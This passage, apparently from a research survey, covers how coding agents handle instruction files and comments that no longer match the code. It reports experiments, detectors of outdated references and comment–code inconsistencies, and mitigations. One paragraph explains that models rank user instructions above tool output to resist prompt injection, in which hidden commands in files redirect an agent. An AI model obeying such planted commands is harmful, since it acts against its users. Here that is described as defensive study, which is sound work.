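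For the shape of the response, 355 of 417 working solutions (85%) matched the code for the same resource. This figure overstates the influence of existing code, because in about half of these runs the code already used the plain form that agents prefer. When the code used the wrapped form, only 148 of 210 runs (70%) matched it, so agents sometimes keep to their habit even when all the nearby code differs from it. Sonnet used the wrapped form in none of its 30 such runs on the Go project, but in all 45 on two other projects.

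### A rule against unanimous code

Zhu and colleagues then made all six handlers in their own program conflict with the option they wanted the agent to use. One version of the task included a written rule to use that option and a statement that the rule took precedence over the existing handlers. Another version included a code example of the option, with no statement of priority. The table shows how many runs out of 15 used the wanted option and passed the tests.

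| Guidance in the task | Sonnet, task number | GPT-6 Sol, task number | Sonnet, response shape | GPT-6 Sol, response shape | Total of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Code example | 0 | 15 | 8 | 15 | 38 |
| Written rule | 15 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 59 |
| Both | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 60 |

An example alone was enough for GPT-6 Sol but unreliable for Sonnet, which may have treated it as one precedent among several. In a separate test, the rule worked in all 60 runs when it was in the task description and in all 60 when it was in the instruction file. In the open-source projects, adding a rule to the instruction file raised the number of successful runs from 0 to 117 out of 120.

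The rule in these tests explicitly set which source agents should follow when text and code disagreed, which an ordinary line in an instruction file doesn't do. The stale-file experiments tested written conventions without such a rule, and agents still followed them.

### A provisional order

Together, the experiments show that agents give the most weight to a written rule, followed by code for the same resource. More distant code and the model's own habits carry less weight, but the order of these last two is unknown.

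| Conflict | What the agents followed |
|---|---|
| Stale convention against consistent code | The convention, in 90.1% of choices (*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*) and in all 39 trials (Mohammadi and colleagues) |
| Rule with stated priority against all existing code | The rule, in 59 of 60 runs (Zhu and colleagues) |
| Code for the same resource against code for another | The same resource, in 347 of 360 runs in each direction (Zhu and colleagues) |
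| All existing code against habit | The code, in 359 of 360 runs (Zhu and colleagues) |
| Distant code against habit, with no closer code | Not tested |

The untested case in the last row is common, since it arises whenever an agent starts a new part of a project. Distant code may have some influence. Sonnet wrapped responses in 8 of 15 runs when only the task handlers did, and in all 15 when the project handlers did too.

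None of these experiments gave an agent a task in which an ordinary comment contradicted the code next to it. They also mostly concern conventions, where code can run whichever convention it follows. A model might respond differently when the disagreement is about a fact it can check, such as whether a function returns seconds.

Agents follow even the highest-ranked source less reliably when there are many rules. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 60 coding tasks with 25 to 35 rules each, and scored every rule separately. Models followed 72–86% of the rules overall, but only 66–79% of those that went against what models tend to do unprompted. The exact percentages are uncertain because another model judged most of the results, and replacing that judge changed 38% of the verdicts in a sample. But all 12 models did worse on the rules that went against their tendencies,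 and the gap was larger among rules that a program could check.

### Do models rank instructions above code?

Xu and Wu attribute the influence of stale instruction files to how text reaches the model. Developers train models to prioritize instructions from the system prompt and the user over text that tools return. This protects an agent from prompt injection, in which someone hides commands in a web page or file. Because the instruction file reaches the model in a user message and existing code arrives as tool output, an outdated description in the file has higher priority than the current code.

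The wording of these files makes this worse. "Use `print()` for progress messages" is a command, even if its author only meant to describe what the code did at the time. In one final reply, Claude Code listed existing files that "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code were at fault.

Xu and Wu correctly predicted from this explanation that agents would follow a stale file even after noticing the conflict, and that a sentence giving the code precedence would reverse the result if they received it as an instruction. Claude Code also introduces the file with an emphatic order to obey it, but Codex CLI has no such text and followed the stale file even more often, in 93.9% of its choices, compared with 86.4% for Claude Code.

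The experiment is causal evidence that the added sentence changes what agents do. It is weaker evidence for the explanation, because almost any account in which models pay attention to explicit directions would make the same two predictions. A better test would keep the stale line the same and change only how the agent encounters it, for instance by putting it in a document the agent happens to open without being told to read it. If Xu and Wu are right, the line should then have much less influence, and the existing code should have more influence when it is pasted into the user's message. Neither they nor the other researchers discussed here have run these tests.

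Some existing results already suggest that the channel is not the whole explanation:

- The written standard in the experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues was an ordinary file in the project, so it presumably reached the agent as tool output, just as the code did. It still won every time, though the apparent order to read it could have given it an instruction's authority. The researchers themselves leave open whether authority, the form of the text or the order of reading made the difference.
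- The code example in the study by Zhu and colleagues was part of the task description, yet Sonnet never followed it for the task number. Arriving in the user's message was not enough. An example isn't a command, though, so this result limits the explanation without refuting it.
- Claude Code followed the stale file in fewer than half of its choices about how to store money and configuration, two of the 16 kinds of convention that Xu and Wu tested. If only the channel mattered, the subject of the rule should have made no difference.

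Xu and Wu also cite Huang and colleagues, who put contradictory rules in different parts of the prompt. Across nine older models, rules in the system prompt, the project's instruction file and the user's request tied for the most influence, ahead of rules in tool and skill descriptions. This comparison doesn't test the claim about code, because a tool's description is fixed text about how to use the tool, not the output it returns. But the result counts against the simpler idea that models follow whatever they read last, since the user's request came last and had no more influence than the system prompt or the instruction file.

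### Copying and missing dates

Models may also copy plausible text that resembles what they have to write. This fits the influence of the task handlers and the adaptation experiments, where models gave copied faults very high probabilities. It doesn't fit the stale-file results well, because agents followed a single sentence in the instruction file even though a consistent codebase offered many examples to copy. Copying is therefore a better explanation for agents' choice of which code to imitate than for their preference for a rule over code.

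A third difficulty is that neither the text nor the code is normally marked to show which is current. Mohammadi and colleagues compare this with computer memory, where hardware can flag a stored copy as out of date. The lack of a flag explains why an agent can't easily resolve the conflict, but not why it chooses the document so consistently. A merely uncertain agent should choose the code more often than these agents did.

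The agents may instead be reasonably guessing that the team has adopted a new rule but not yet converted its old code. Researchers could test this by adding a date to the stale line, or a note in the project's history that the team has since abandoned the rule. An agent that was judging the team's intent should respond to such evidence even without a sentence stating which source takes precedence.

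### Evidence from inside models

All of these explanations are based on what agents did. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) studied how a conflict affects a model internally, using four small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They wrote 45 short Python functions with matching descriptions, then made two conflicting versions of each by changing either a word in a comment or name, or a small piece of the code. For instance, they might change "even" to "odd" in the description of code that still tests for even numbers.

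When the models had to predict a function's output, a conflict between the code and its description lowered accuracy by 39.7 percentage points on average, and up to 49% of answers matched the misleading description. The size of the drop isn't typical of ordinary code, because the researchers required each pair of code and description to produce a conflict in at least one of the models. The errors carried over into tests the models wrote, where 18% to 42% of the checks expected what the description implied. Up to 15% of the checks could not reveal the conflict because they used inputs for which the code and the description agreed.

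The researchers then used activation patching. A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a set of numbers for every token. They ran a model on the matching and conflicting versions, copied the numbers for one token at one layer from one run into the other, and measured how far this shifted the model's preference between answers. A score of 1 means the preference shifted all the way to that of the other run.

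Scores were close to 1 at the changed word in the early layers and at the last token in the final layers. The method nearly guarantees this, because the two prompts differ only at the changed word and the model computes its answer from the last token. In the middle layers, which are more informative, the effect of the conflict had spread to only a few tokens, typically one, with a median score of about 0.5. In the "even" and "odd" example, one of these tokens was the `0` in the code's test for even numbers, so the false word had apparently changed how the model represented the code itself.

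This is causal evidence that a misleading word can alter how a small model processes code. It doesn't test whether instructions take priority over tool output, because the models received everything in one prompt. The same method could compare the effect of a stale line in a user message with that of the same line in tool output, at least in open models.

*Inside Out* (Imani, Moshirpour and Ahmed, 2025) examined whether models represent comments as a distinct concept. In three 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, a simple classifier trained on 15 pairs of files could detect from internal activations whether a Java file contained comments, with a median accuracy above 90%. The researchers then shifted those activations to make the model process commented code as if it had no comments, or the reverse. Performance changed by between −90% and +67%, depending on the model and task.

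The most extreme results are less impressive than they look. The 67% gain came from a translation test with only 12 programs that had the relevant type of comment, so a few programs could account for it. The researchers also didn't check whether an equally large shift in a random direction would have similar effects. They changed whether comments seemed to be present, not whether the comments were true.

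Two other kinds of evidence are weaker. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) found that models wrote better code when tests were placed beside the functions they test. It partly explains this result using attention, a measure of how strongly a model links one token to another. But the study uses a single data structure as its task, and attention doesn't establish cause. In Vitale and colleagues' token analysis of bug fixes, mentioned earlier, the comments that mattered least differed between the two models.

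Models may be less affected by errors in comments they write for themselves than by errors in comments already in the file. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026) found that replacing the content of a model's own comments with wrong content left Pass@1 unchanged. This may be because the model has already chosen a solution when it writes the comment, whereas a comment already in the file can influence that choice.

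### What agents read and whether they check it

A document can mislead an agent only if it reaches the model. In *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, Gao and Chen (2026) examined logs of 557 real coding sessions shared by developers. Agents in these sessions read, searched, wrote or edited project documentation 3,033 times. Instruction files accounted for 35.4% of these interactions, the agents' own plans and notes for 25.1%, and API references for only 1.3%.

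The logs omit instruction files that the harness loads automatically, so agents are exposed to those files more often than the logs record. The logs also omit code comments and any documentation that agents read on the web. A language model assigned the labels for the working notes category, and nobody checked them by hand. Even so, the figures suggest that an error in an instruction file reaches agents far more often than one in a project's API reference.

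After 2,034 failures, agents' first step was to read documentation in 5.4% of cases and code in 31%. They ran a test within the three steps after consulting a document in 0.5% of cases, compared with 2.2% at other points in the same sessions. A difference remained after Gao and Chen adjusted for the stage of the work.

They found no case in which an agent explicitly checked code against a document. In a separate set of pull requests written by agents, when code and documentation first changed in different commits, the code changed first 82.5% of the time, so an agent that trusts documents without checking them would often be trusting the older source.

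Agents may compare the text with the code even when no check is visible, because a comparison made in the model's reasoning leaves no tool call. In the experiment by Xu and Wu, Claude Code noticed the stale conventions, but a log of its tool calls would have shown only that it opened the code.

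## Finding comments and documentation that no longer match the code

Coding agents show few signs of checking documents against code, and people often edit an instruction file without noticing its outdated lines. Programs can do some of this checking. The simplest ones look for mentions of names that have disappeared from a project, while others try to detect when a comment no longer describes the code correctly.

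### Names that have disappeared

Tan, Wagner and Treude (2022), in *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*, introduced DOCER, a program that finds outdated names in a project's documentation. It works in four steps:

1. It collects the project's README file and wiki pages.
2. It picks out anything that looks like code, using patterns called regular expressions. One pattern matches text such as `ArrayList<String>`, and another matches anything the author put in backticks, the usual way to mark code in these documents.
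3. It goes back to the version of the project from when someone last edited the document, and counts exact matches for each name in the code. A matching file name or path also counts.
4. It counts again in the latest version. If the count has fallen to zero and the document still contains the name, DOCER reports the name as outdated.

The older version is necessary because documents mention many names that were never in the code, such as other companies' products. DOCER ignores a name that has no matches in either version.

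For example, a page about installing glog, Google's logging library, mentioned `DGFLAGS_NAMESPACE`. That name had one match in the code when someone last edited the page, but a programmer renamed it in June 2018. Another name on the page, `fPIC`, went from 21 matches to none. When the researchers reported both, the maintainer deleted the page.

A name that appears in the documentation but not in the code isn't always a mistake. The researchers sent reports to 15 active Google projects in which they had confirmed at least one outdated name by hand. Four projects responded positively, four called the report a false alarm and seven had not replied. In one of the false alarms, a build setting was no longer in the code, but people with several versions of Python installed still needed it. Change logs also cause false alarms because they mention deleted code on purpose. *Wait, wasn't that code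 here before?* (2023) describes a version of DOCER for GitHub that lets developers list names the tool should skip.

### How common outdated references are

Tan and colleagues ran DOCER on the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects and on Google's own projects. In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) later applied DOCER's search patterns to instruction files such as AGENTS.md. They use "context rot" to mean that an instruction file gradually stops matching its project, although the term more often means that models perform worse as their input grows.

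| Documents checked | Projects with an outdated reference | Outdated references |
|---|---|---|
| README and wiki pages, popular projects | 265 of 918 (28.9%) | 7,910 of 201,852 (3.9%) |
| README and wiki pages, Google projects | 101 of 1,879 (5.4%) | 1,283 of 48,078 (2.7%) |
| Instruction files, random sample of public projects | 82 of 356 (23.0%) | 230 of 18,048 (1.27%) |

The first two rows leave out projects whose documentation had no names in common with the code. In the popular projects, the outdated references had been wrong for 4.7 years on average.

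In the last row, 23.0% of projects have at least one outdated reference, while 1.27% of all checked references are outdated. The first figure is much higher because each project had about 51 checked references on average. An agent that reads one of these files will find that nearly all the names in it still exist.

The 23.0% figure is also uncertain. When one of the two researchers checked 50 of the flagged references by hand, 32 were genuine, 12 were false alarms and 6 were unclear.

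Nobody repeated this check to measure how far another reader would agree. At least half of the 82 projects counted as affected had only one flagged reference, and any whose flag was a false alarm shouldn't be counted. The count could also be too low, because the method misses outdated references added after the file was created.

The original DOCER starts its comparison from the document's last edit, so it misses any name that had already disappeared from the code by then. In the cog project described earlier, every later edit to the instruction file would have reset the comparison. Treude and Baltes avoid this by starting from the file's first version, but that creates the problem with later additions.

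A check that doesn't use history gives much higher numbers. Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, looked at 452 of the most popular GitHub repositories, about half of which had an instruction file. In the median file that named any paths, between 9.5% and 22% of the paths did not exist, depending on what counted as a path. Some of these may never have been meant to exist in the repository, such as a path for a file that the agent should create, so Gholinejad doesn't treat a missing path as proof that an instruction is wrong.

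Evidence is mixed on how often people revisit these files. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* cites a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed after their first commit. But *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a census of popular public repositories in which four in five sets of agent instructions had been edited later. People seldom discuss edits to these files. In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026) examined 383 pull requests (proposed changes) that touched such files and found relevant discussion between people in only 17.

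### Comments whose meaning no longer fits

A comment can be false even if every name in it exists in the code. Researchers call this a comment–code inconsistency, and *CCISOLVER* (Zhong, Huo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to detect one. Just-in-time detection examines a code change before the programmer commits it, using the old code, the new code and the comment. Post-hoc detection uses only one version of the code and its comment.

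The `retry_delay` example shows the difference. Suppose this was the change that made its comment false, with removed lines marked by a minus sign and added lines by a plus sign:

```diff
 def retry_delay(attempt):
     # Time to wait before the next attempt, in seconds.
-    return 0.5 * 2 ** attempt
+    return 500 * 2 ** attempt
```

A post-hoc detector gets only the new line and the comment. Nothing in the function contradicts the comment, because a delay of 500 seconds is long but possible. A just-in-time detector also gets the old line, where the number was 0.5. The number grew by a factor of exactly 1,000 while the comment stayed the same, which suggests that the unit changed from seconds to milliseconds.

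The division by 1,000 in `reconnect` would confirm this, but the just-in-time detectors compared below examine one method at a time. They also handle only the description above a method, not comments inside it, so a programmer would have to move this comment before the detectors could check it.

Just-in-time detection assumes that the comment was correct before the change, so it isn't designed to find a comment that was wrong from the start. A project with years of old comments also needs post-hoc detection, for which it can use DocPrism, described earlier.

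### Detectors and their false alarms

Researchers train these detectors on past code changes, mostly from a dataset called JITDATA, which has 40,688 examples from 1,518 Java projects. The old comment is labeled inconsistent with the new code if the programmer changed the comment along with the code, and consistent if the programmer left it alone.

Zhong, Huo and colleagues checked 600 of the examples labelled inconsistent by hand and found that 274 of them (45.67%) were not inconsistent. In most of these, the programmer had only added or removed detail in the comment. One had shortened "Removes the account with the primary key from the database" to "Removes the account from the database", and both versions were true.

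The researchers then built a cleaner dataset, CCIBench, with 22,360 examples. They filtered out trivial edits such as corrected typos, and kept an inconsistent example only if at least two of three language models agreed with the label. Their hand check did not cover the "consistent" examples. Some of these may contain outdated comments that a detector should find, because a programmer may have left a comment unchanged by forgetting to update it.

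Their system, CCISolver, marks each piece of a change as added, deleted, replaced or kept. A small neural network then compares the marked change and the new code with the comment. *Larger Is Not Always Better* (Nguyen, Bui and Nguyen, 2025) introduces a detector called CARL-CCI, which also lists the removed code and the added code separately. In the example above, `0.5` would go in one list and `500` in the other.

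The table gives results on CCIBench. Precision is the share of warnings that are right, recall is the share of inconsistencies that the detector finds, and F1 combines the two.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given four similar examples | 84.76% | 80.94% | 82.81% |
| CCISolver | 89.84% | 89.25% | 89.54% |
| CARL-CCI | 94.01% | 92.77% | 93.38% |

CARL-CCI has only 110 million parameters, yet it also beat three models of about 7 billion parameters each that Nguyen and colleagues had trained on the same data. Most of its advantage comes from presenting the code change with the edits marked and separated. Without this, its F1 fell to 90.23%.

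These precision figures would be much lower in everyday use, because half of the test examples are inconsistent. CARL-CCI's scores imply that it wrongly flags about 6% of correct comments. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 code changes make a comment false. CARL-CCI would find about 46 of them and raise about 56 false alarms, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong. CCISolver would find about 45 and raise about 96 false alarms. The 5% rate is only an illustration, but the share of warnings that are false rises as real inconsistencies become rarer.

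### Rewriting the comment

CCISolver also tries to repair the comments it flags, using a larger model trained for the purpose. Two of the researchers judged its repairs of 150 comments that really were inconsistent with the code, and accepted 65.33% of them.

*LLMCup* (Ge, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) focuses on rewriting the comments. GPT-4o writes four versions of the new comment, using prompts with zero, one, three and five similar examples, and a second model picks the best. In one case from JetBrains, a method was changed to return true or false instead of a set of names. Two older tools, CUP and HebCup, left in the comment's statement that the method returned a list of names. LLMCup replaced it with "returns true if successful".

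On 8,125 test cases, LLMCup's comment matched the programmer's new comment 38.3% of the time, compared with 25.7% for HebCup and 17.7% for CUP. Nearly all of this gain came from GPT-4o, which reached 37.0% by itself with five examples. When LLMCup's comment didn't match, it could be far off, and on average its comments needed slightly more editing than the older tools' comments to become the programmer's version.

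Matching the programmer's comment is an imperfect goal, however. In the JetBrains case, the programmer had deleted the part about the return value, so LLMCup's more informative comment counted as wrong. People who compared LLMCup's comments with the programmers' rated LLMCup's higher on average.

All these repair tools treat the code as correct. If a change introduces a bug, updating the old comment can remove evidence of the bug, so it is safer for the tool to propose the new comment and let a programmer decide.

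### Models that reject correct code

A team could instead ask a general-purpose model whether the code does what its description requires. Jin and Chen (2026) tested this in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* with short programming problems, each with a correct solution and a faulty one. The models couldn't run the code and had to answer yes or no. In some cases they also had to give an explanation, and in others an explanation and a corrected version if the answer was no. The table shows how often they rejected correct solutions to HumanEval problems.

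| Model | Yes or no only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

Every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct solutions when asked only for a yes or no, and more when also asked for a fix. Asking for a fix may suggest to the model that the solution is faulty. The models also accepted fewer faulty solutions under that prompt, so asking for a fix made them stricter in general, not more accurate.

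Nearly half of the 4,190 explanations for wrong rejections cited a logic error that didn't exist, and another 14% cited a made-up requirement. Some rejections may have been fair, since short benchmark descriptions can leave out details, but missing details can't easily explain why GPT-4o rejected almost three times as many solutions under a different prompt.

Jin and Chen reduced the problem by running the code. When a model rejected a solution and proposed a fix, their filter ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If the original passed and the fix changed nothing or made things worse, the filter reversed the rejection. Wrong rejections on HumanEval fell from an average of 54.8% to 16.3%, though in most cases the models accepted slightly more faulty code. However, the benchmark's tests already determine which solutions are correct, and a project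 often has no such test for a comment about units or purpose.

### Code changes that leave the documentation alone

It is much easier to check whether a change touched any documentation. De Michele and Tantithamthavorn (2026), in *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, checked this for 29,669 pull requests that coding agents wrote between December 2024 and August 2025. In 63.2% of them, the agent changed code but no documentation file. The share was 55.2% for new features and 77.5% for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does.

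The researchers call these cases documentation drift, but they measured only whether documentation was updated, not whether it needed to be. Refactoring, for example, often requires no new documentation. They didn't count comments inside code files as documentation, but they did count unrelated lines in a change log. They also had no comparable data on human programmers, so the figure doesn't show that agents are worse than people.

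Files that an agent changed without also changing the documentation were 8.6% to 11.7% more likely to need a bug fix later, depending on the period. Within 30 days, 15.3% of them had a fix, compared with 14.1% of files changed along with documentation. Within 90 days, the figures were 16.6% and 14.9%.

This is weak evidence that missing documentation causes bugs. The comparison does not account for the type of task, the agent or how often a file had changed before, and a later fix may concern an older bug. The direction of the result also depends on whether fixes are counted by pull request or by file. Pull requests with documentation had 79% more later fixes than those without, mainly because they were 3.9 times larger. Counting by file removes this size problem but not the others.

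The documentation gaps also tended to persist. Within 90 days, later pull requests that included documentation touched 24% of the undocumented files, compared with 48% of the documented ones.

### Learning from support questions

*Mind the Gap* (Masoero, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that looks for places where documentation is inadequate. It ran for 43 days on support requests for an internal service that analyses experiments. For each request, an agent drafted an answer using only the documentation, and an engineer answered as usual. A second agent compared the two answers and recorded anything the engineer had to add. Another agent then drafted a correction to the documentation, which a person had to approve.

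In one case, a user's long-running analysis disappeared. The agent offered plausible explanations from the documentation, but the engineer knew that a system update had restarted the machine and that the restarted job had hit a time limit. The documentation didn't mention the limit, so the system recorded the omission as a gap.

The system handled 499 requests and found 92 gaps. More than 90% of the gaps were missing information, and few were outdated statements. This may be typical of support requests, since people ask about what they can't find but have no reason to ask about a false statement they believe.

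A separate agent was supposed to catch outdated statements by watching for code changes. It used a list that linked 21 documents to the code they described, and it found none in the 43 days. The pilot can't show whether the agent missed changes that made those documents false or there were no such changes.

Corrections seemed to help. For 35 gaps, the agent answered the original request again using the updated documentation, and a panel of three models rated the new answer better in 25 cases. The test didn't cover new requests on the same topics. Masoero also didn't measure how long people spent reviewing the corrections, so it is unclear whether the system saves work overall.

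### Obsolete advice with valid names

None of these tools would reliably find abandoned conventions, the most harmful kind of stale instruction described earlier. In the example where the instruction file requires `print` but the project has switched to `logging`, DOCER would find nothing wrong, because `print` is still a valid name and probably still appears in the code. Supabase's line about React 18 would also pass, since the project still used React. The comment detectors wouldn't examine either line, because neither describes a particular method.

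Descriptions of a project's structure are also hard to check. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites a study that found that 72.6% of 328 Claude Code instruction files had a section on architecture. A line such as "only the storage module talks to the database" can become false when someone adds a single database call elsewhere, even though the module and the database both still exist. Treude and Baltes suggest adapting older tools that compare a system's design with its code, but they haven't tested this on instruction files.

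A team could write its own check for an important rule. For example, if the documentation says to use `print`, the check could count how many files use `print` and how many use `logging`. If most use `logging`, the rule is probably out of date, but someone who knows what the team decided still has to confirm that.

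## Reducing the harm while the model edits

Such a check finds only what its author thought to look for, so models will still edit code accompanied by some false text. One way to limit the damage is to decide in advance which source the model should follow when code and text disagree. Recent studies suggest different answers.

### Code first or text first

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* recommends the extra sentence described earlier, which made agents "follow the conventions used in the existing code" in about nine choices out of ten. The argument for following existing code is that it runs and is current, while an instruction file describes the project as it was when someone wrote the line. The extra sentence works even if nobody has found the outdated line.

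The sentence also asks the agent to list each inconsistency in its final reply. Both agents did so in all 160 runs with the sentence, whereas Codex CLI mentioned a conflict in only 2 of its 80 runs without it. A maintainer can use the list to correct the file, which is better than deleting the line. Telling a model to ignore comments is cruder, because it also discards the accurate ones.

The argument for putting text ahead of code is that code shows what programmers chose but seldom why, as Zhu and colleagues point out. An old pattern may be a requirement, a habit or something the team is trying to remove. Early in a migration, nearly all the code still uses the old pattern, and the new one may appear only in a written rule. An agent that puts code first will then add more of the old pattern, which gives later agents more examples to copy.

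In some of the trials by Mohammadi and colleagues, agents followed a good written standard instead of worse code. If the prompt had told them to trust code over text, they would probably have copied the worse code, but nobody has tested this.

Code first is probably the better default for a project whose instruction file nobody maintains. During a migration it is a bad one.

### A migration that the code has not finished

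Zhu and colleagues use the choice between numeric and text ids as their main example. Suppose, in an invented version of it, that a web service returns its tasks like this:

```python
def list_tasks():
    return [{"id": task.id, "title": task.title}
            for task in all_tasks()]
```

The ids have become so large that JavaScript, the language web pages use, can't store them exactly as numbers. It rounds 9007199254740993 to 9007199254740992, so a click on one task can open another. The team decides to send ids as text and adds a line to the instruction file:

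```text
Return task ids as strings.
```

Before anyone has converted the old handlers, a user asks for a new one that returns a single task. Here are the two possible edits:

```python
# Follows the existing code
def get_task(task_id):
    task = find_task(task_id)
    return {"id": task.id, "title": task.title}

# Follows the instruction
def get_task(task_id):
    task = find_task(task_id)
    return {"id": str(task.id), "title": task.title}
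```

The first version repeats the bug the team is trying to remove. If the agent also reports the inconsistency, a reviewer might catch the bug, but in an unattended run the wrong version may go straight into the project.

A better instruction would leave less to guess:

```text
Return task ids as strings in new handlers. Older handlers still
return numbers until we convert them. Do not copy them.
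```

In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, written rules with a stated priority worked more reliably than code examples. They also want projects to record the reasons for a decision, which would help an agent judge whether it still applies. However, if a project has such a rule and a user's personal instruction file contains the code-first sentence, the agent receives two instructions that are each supposed to take priority. The project's rule is more specific, so it should probably take precedence, but neither study tested the two together.

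### Commands and descriptions

Xu and Wu suggest that developers train models to treat commands differently from descriptions of the code. "Run the tests before you commit" is a command to the agent, and nothing in the code can make it false. "We use print for progress messages" is a description, so a model can check it against the code. The table applies this distinction to two more lines from earlier examples.

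| Line in the instruction file | What the agent can check | What to do if the code disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests before you commit | Nothing | Does not arise |
| We use `print` for progress messages | What the existing code uses | Follow the code and report the line |
| Run `pytest tests/ifds` | Whether the folder exists | Find the tests and report the line |
| Return task ids as strings | What the existing handlers return | Find out whether the rule is old or new |

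The third line is a command that contains a checkable fact, so an agent can carry out the command's purpose without assuming that the path is correct. The last line is hard to interpret because it could be an outdated description or a decision that hasn't been implemented yet, and the wording would be the same either way.

The project's version history can often show whether the rule is current. If the team wrote the rule after the handlers, it is probably a new decision. If the team changed all the handlers after writing the rule, the rule is probably stale. An agent can check this with a command or two, but it would need a reason to. Xu and Wu did not train or test a model that makes these distinctions.

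### Asking before editing

An agent that can't tell which source is right could ask. Zhang, Yu and colleagues tried this in 2024 in *Instruct or Interact?*, the study that classified GPT-3.5's errors when it adapted code to Python classes. Their method has three parts:

1. The prompt contains more of the class, including the full code and documentation of methods that don't depend on the missing one. It also names the libraries, fields and methods that the new code should use.
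2. The model first receives only the class, and gets the task and the reused code in a second message.
3. The model asks up to three questions about anything unclear. A person or a second copy of the model answers, and then the first model writes the code.

The researchers tested the method on 200 methods, with five attempts at each.

| Prompt | Pass@1 | Solved at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
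| Original prompt | 52.7% | 61.0% |
| Richer prompt, no questions | 71.2% | 78.0% |
| Questions answered by a second model | 71.8% | 82.5% |
| Questions answered by a person | 74.5% | 87.0% |
| Second model reviews the finished code instead | 65.2% | 80.0% |

Most of the improvement in Pass@1 came from the richer prompt. Answers from a person added about three points, and answers from a second model added less than one. This makes sense because the second model had no information about the requirements that the first lacked. With a person answering, the method fixed 159 of the 202 defects that the researchers found earlier, including 8 of the 11 caused by ambiguous wording. But the 1,000 conversations took people 96 hours, almost six minutes each.

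A much simpler remedy, removing the misleading code from the prompt, helped GPT-3.5 almost as much as surrounding that code with better information. Across all 410 methods in the benchmark, the model scored 52.3% when it adapted the reused code and 67.8% when it did so with the richer prompt. It scored 65.3% when it wrote each method from scratch with the original amount of context. GPT-3.5 is now very old, so these scores are mainly of historical interest, and the remedy is available only when the reused code is dispensable.

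Later work studies when models should ask for clarification and what they should ask. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) uses one model to detect unclear requests and another trained to write the questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses rewards to train models to ask better questions about software tasks. *ClarEval* (2026) measures how well models ask for clarification when HumanEval problems are vague or missing details. Its prompt tells the model to ask if anything is unclear, so it doesn't measure how often a model would ask without being told to.

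In *SWE-Clar* (2026), a coding agent asks questions about the requirements in a separate phase before it builds a whole program. A simulated client answers from the full requirements, and another agent checks each answer before the coding agent sees it. The benchmark scores the coding agent's understanding of the requirements separately from its program, which is useful because an agent can ask good questions and still write bad code.

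*CONTRA* (2026) has the most direct way to keep a model from asking too many questions. For each possible question, it generates programs based on different answers and runs them. It keeps the question only if the programs behave differently. With four coding agents, it balanced asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones better than the other methods compared. It also did better than the coding agents Claude Code and OpenHands when they used the same model.

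In the retry example, CONTRA's filter should keep a question about whether `retry_delay` returns seconds or milliseconds, if the comparison records the length of the pauses. But a model has to think of the question first, and the false comment already appears to answer it. This is the main weakness of asking questions as a remedy for misleading context. The later methods and benchmarks mostly deal with missing or vague information, which is easier to notice than a clear but false statement.

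### A warning at the start of the session

A harness could instead warn the model about text that may be out of date. *Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes a script that does this in a multiplayer game project. Claude Code wrote the game's 108,000 lines of C#, and the project also has about 26,000 lines of instructions and documentation for agents.

When a session starts, the script reads the project's recent commits and a list of which files belong to which part of the game. If the code for one part has changed but its document has not, the script adds a warning to the model's context that the document may be out of date.

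On at least two occasions, outdated documents led agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes, and Vasilopoulos had to find the cause by hand. In the case Vasilopoulos describes, the combat document still named old data fields for the characters' statistics, although the game now computed those statistics differently. The agent connected the damage calculation to the old fields. The code looked correct, and the error appeared only in testing.

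The script detects changes but doesn't check whether they make the document false. A harmless change can trigger a warning, and an unrelated edit to the document could prevent one. If the list of files had linked the character statistics only to their own document, changing them would not have produced a warning about the combat document.

Vasilopoulos didn't measure how often the script's warnings were right. Even with the script available, keeping the documents current took one to two hours a week, including a review of all of them every two weeks. The evidence comes from one developer and one project, with no comparison group.

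### What tests catch and miss

Running the tests catches an edit that breaks something they check, as it did with the damage calculation. Following an outdated convention usually breaks nothing, so most runs in the stale-file experiment passed their tests.

A team can turn an important convention into a test. This one would reject the wrong version of `get_task`:

```python
def test_task_id_is_text():
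    assert isinstance(get_task(7)["id"], str)
```

A test can also go out of date, but it will fail when someone changes the code, whereas an outdated comment or document gives no sign that it is wrong.

Tests are no help if they don't run, as with the outdated test command in pyflow, which the shell reported as a success. Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest several guards, including a shell setting called `pipefail`:

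```text
$ set -o pipefail
$ pytest tests/ifds | tail -20
no tests ran in 0.00s
ERROR: file or directory not found: tests/ifds
$ echo $?
4
```

The shell now reports pytest's error code instead of 0, but a passing test run can look like a failure if `head` cuts off its output early. A harness could also treat "no tests ran" as a failure, or flag paths in the instruction file that don't exist. The experiment varied only the instruction file, so it doesn't show how much these guards would help.

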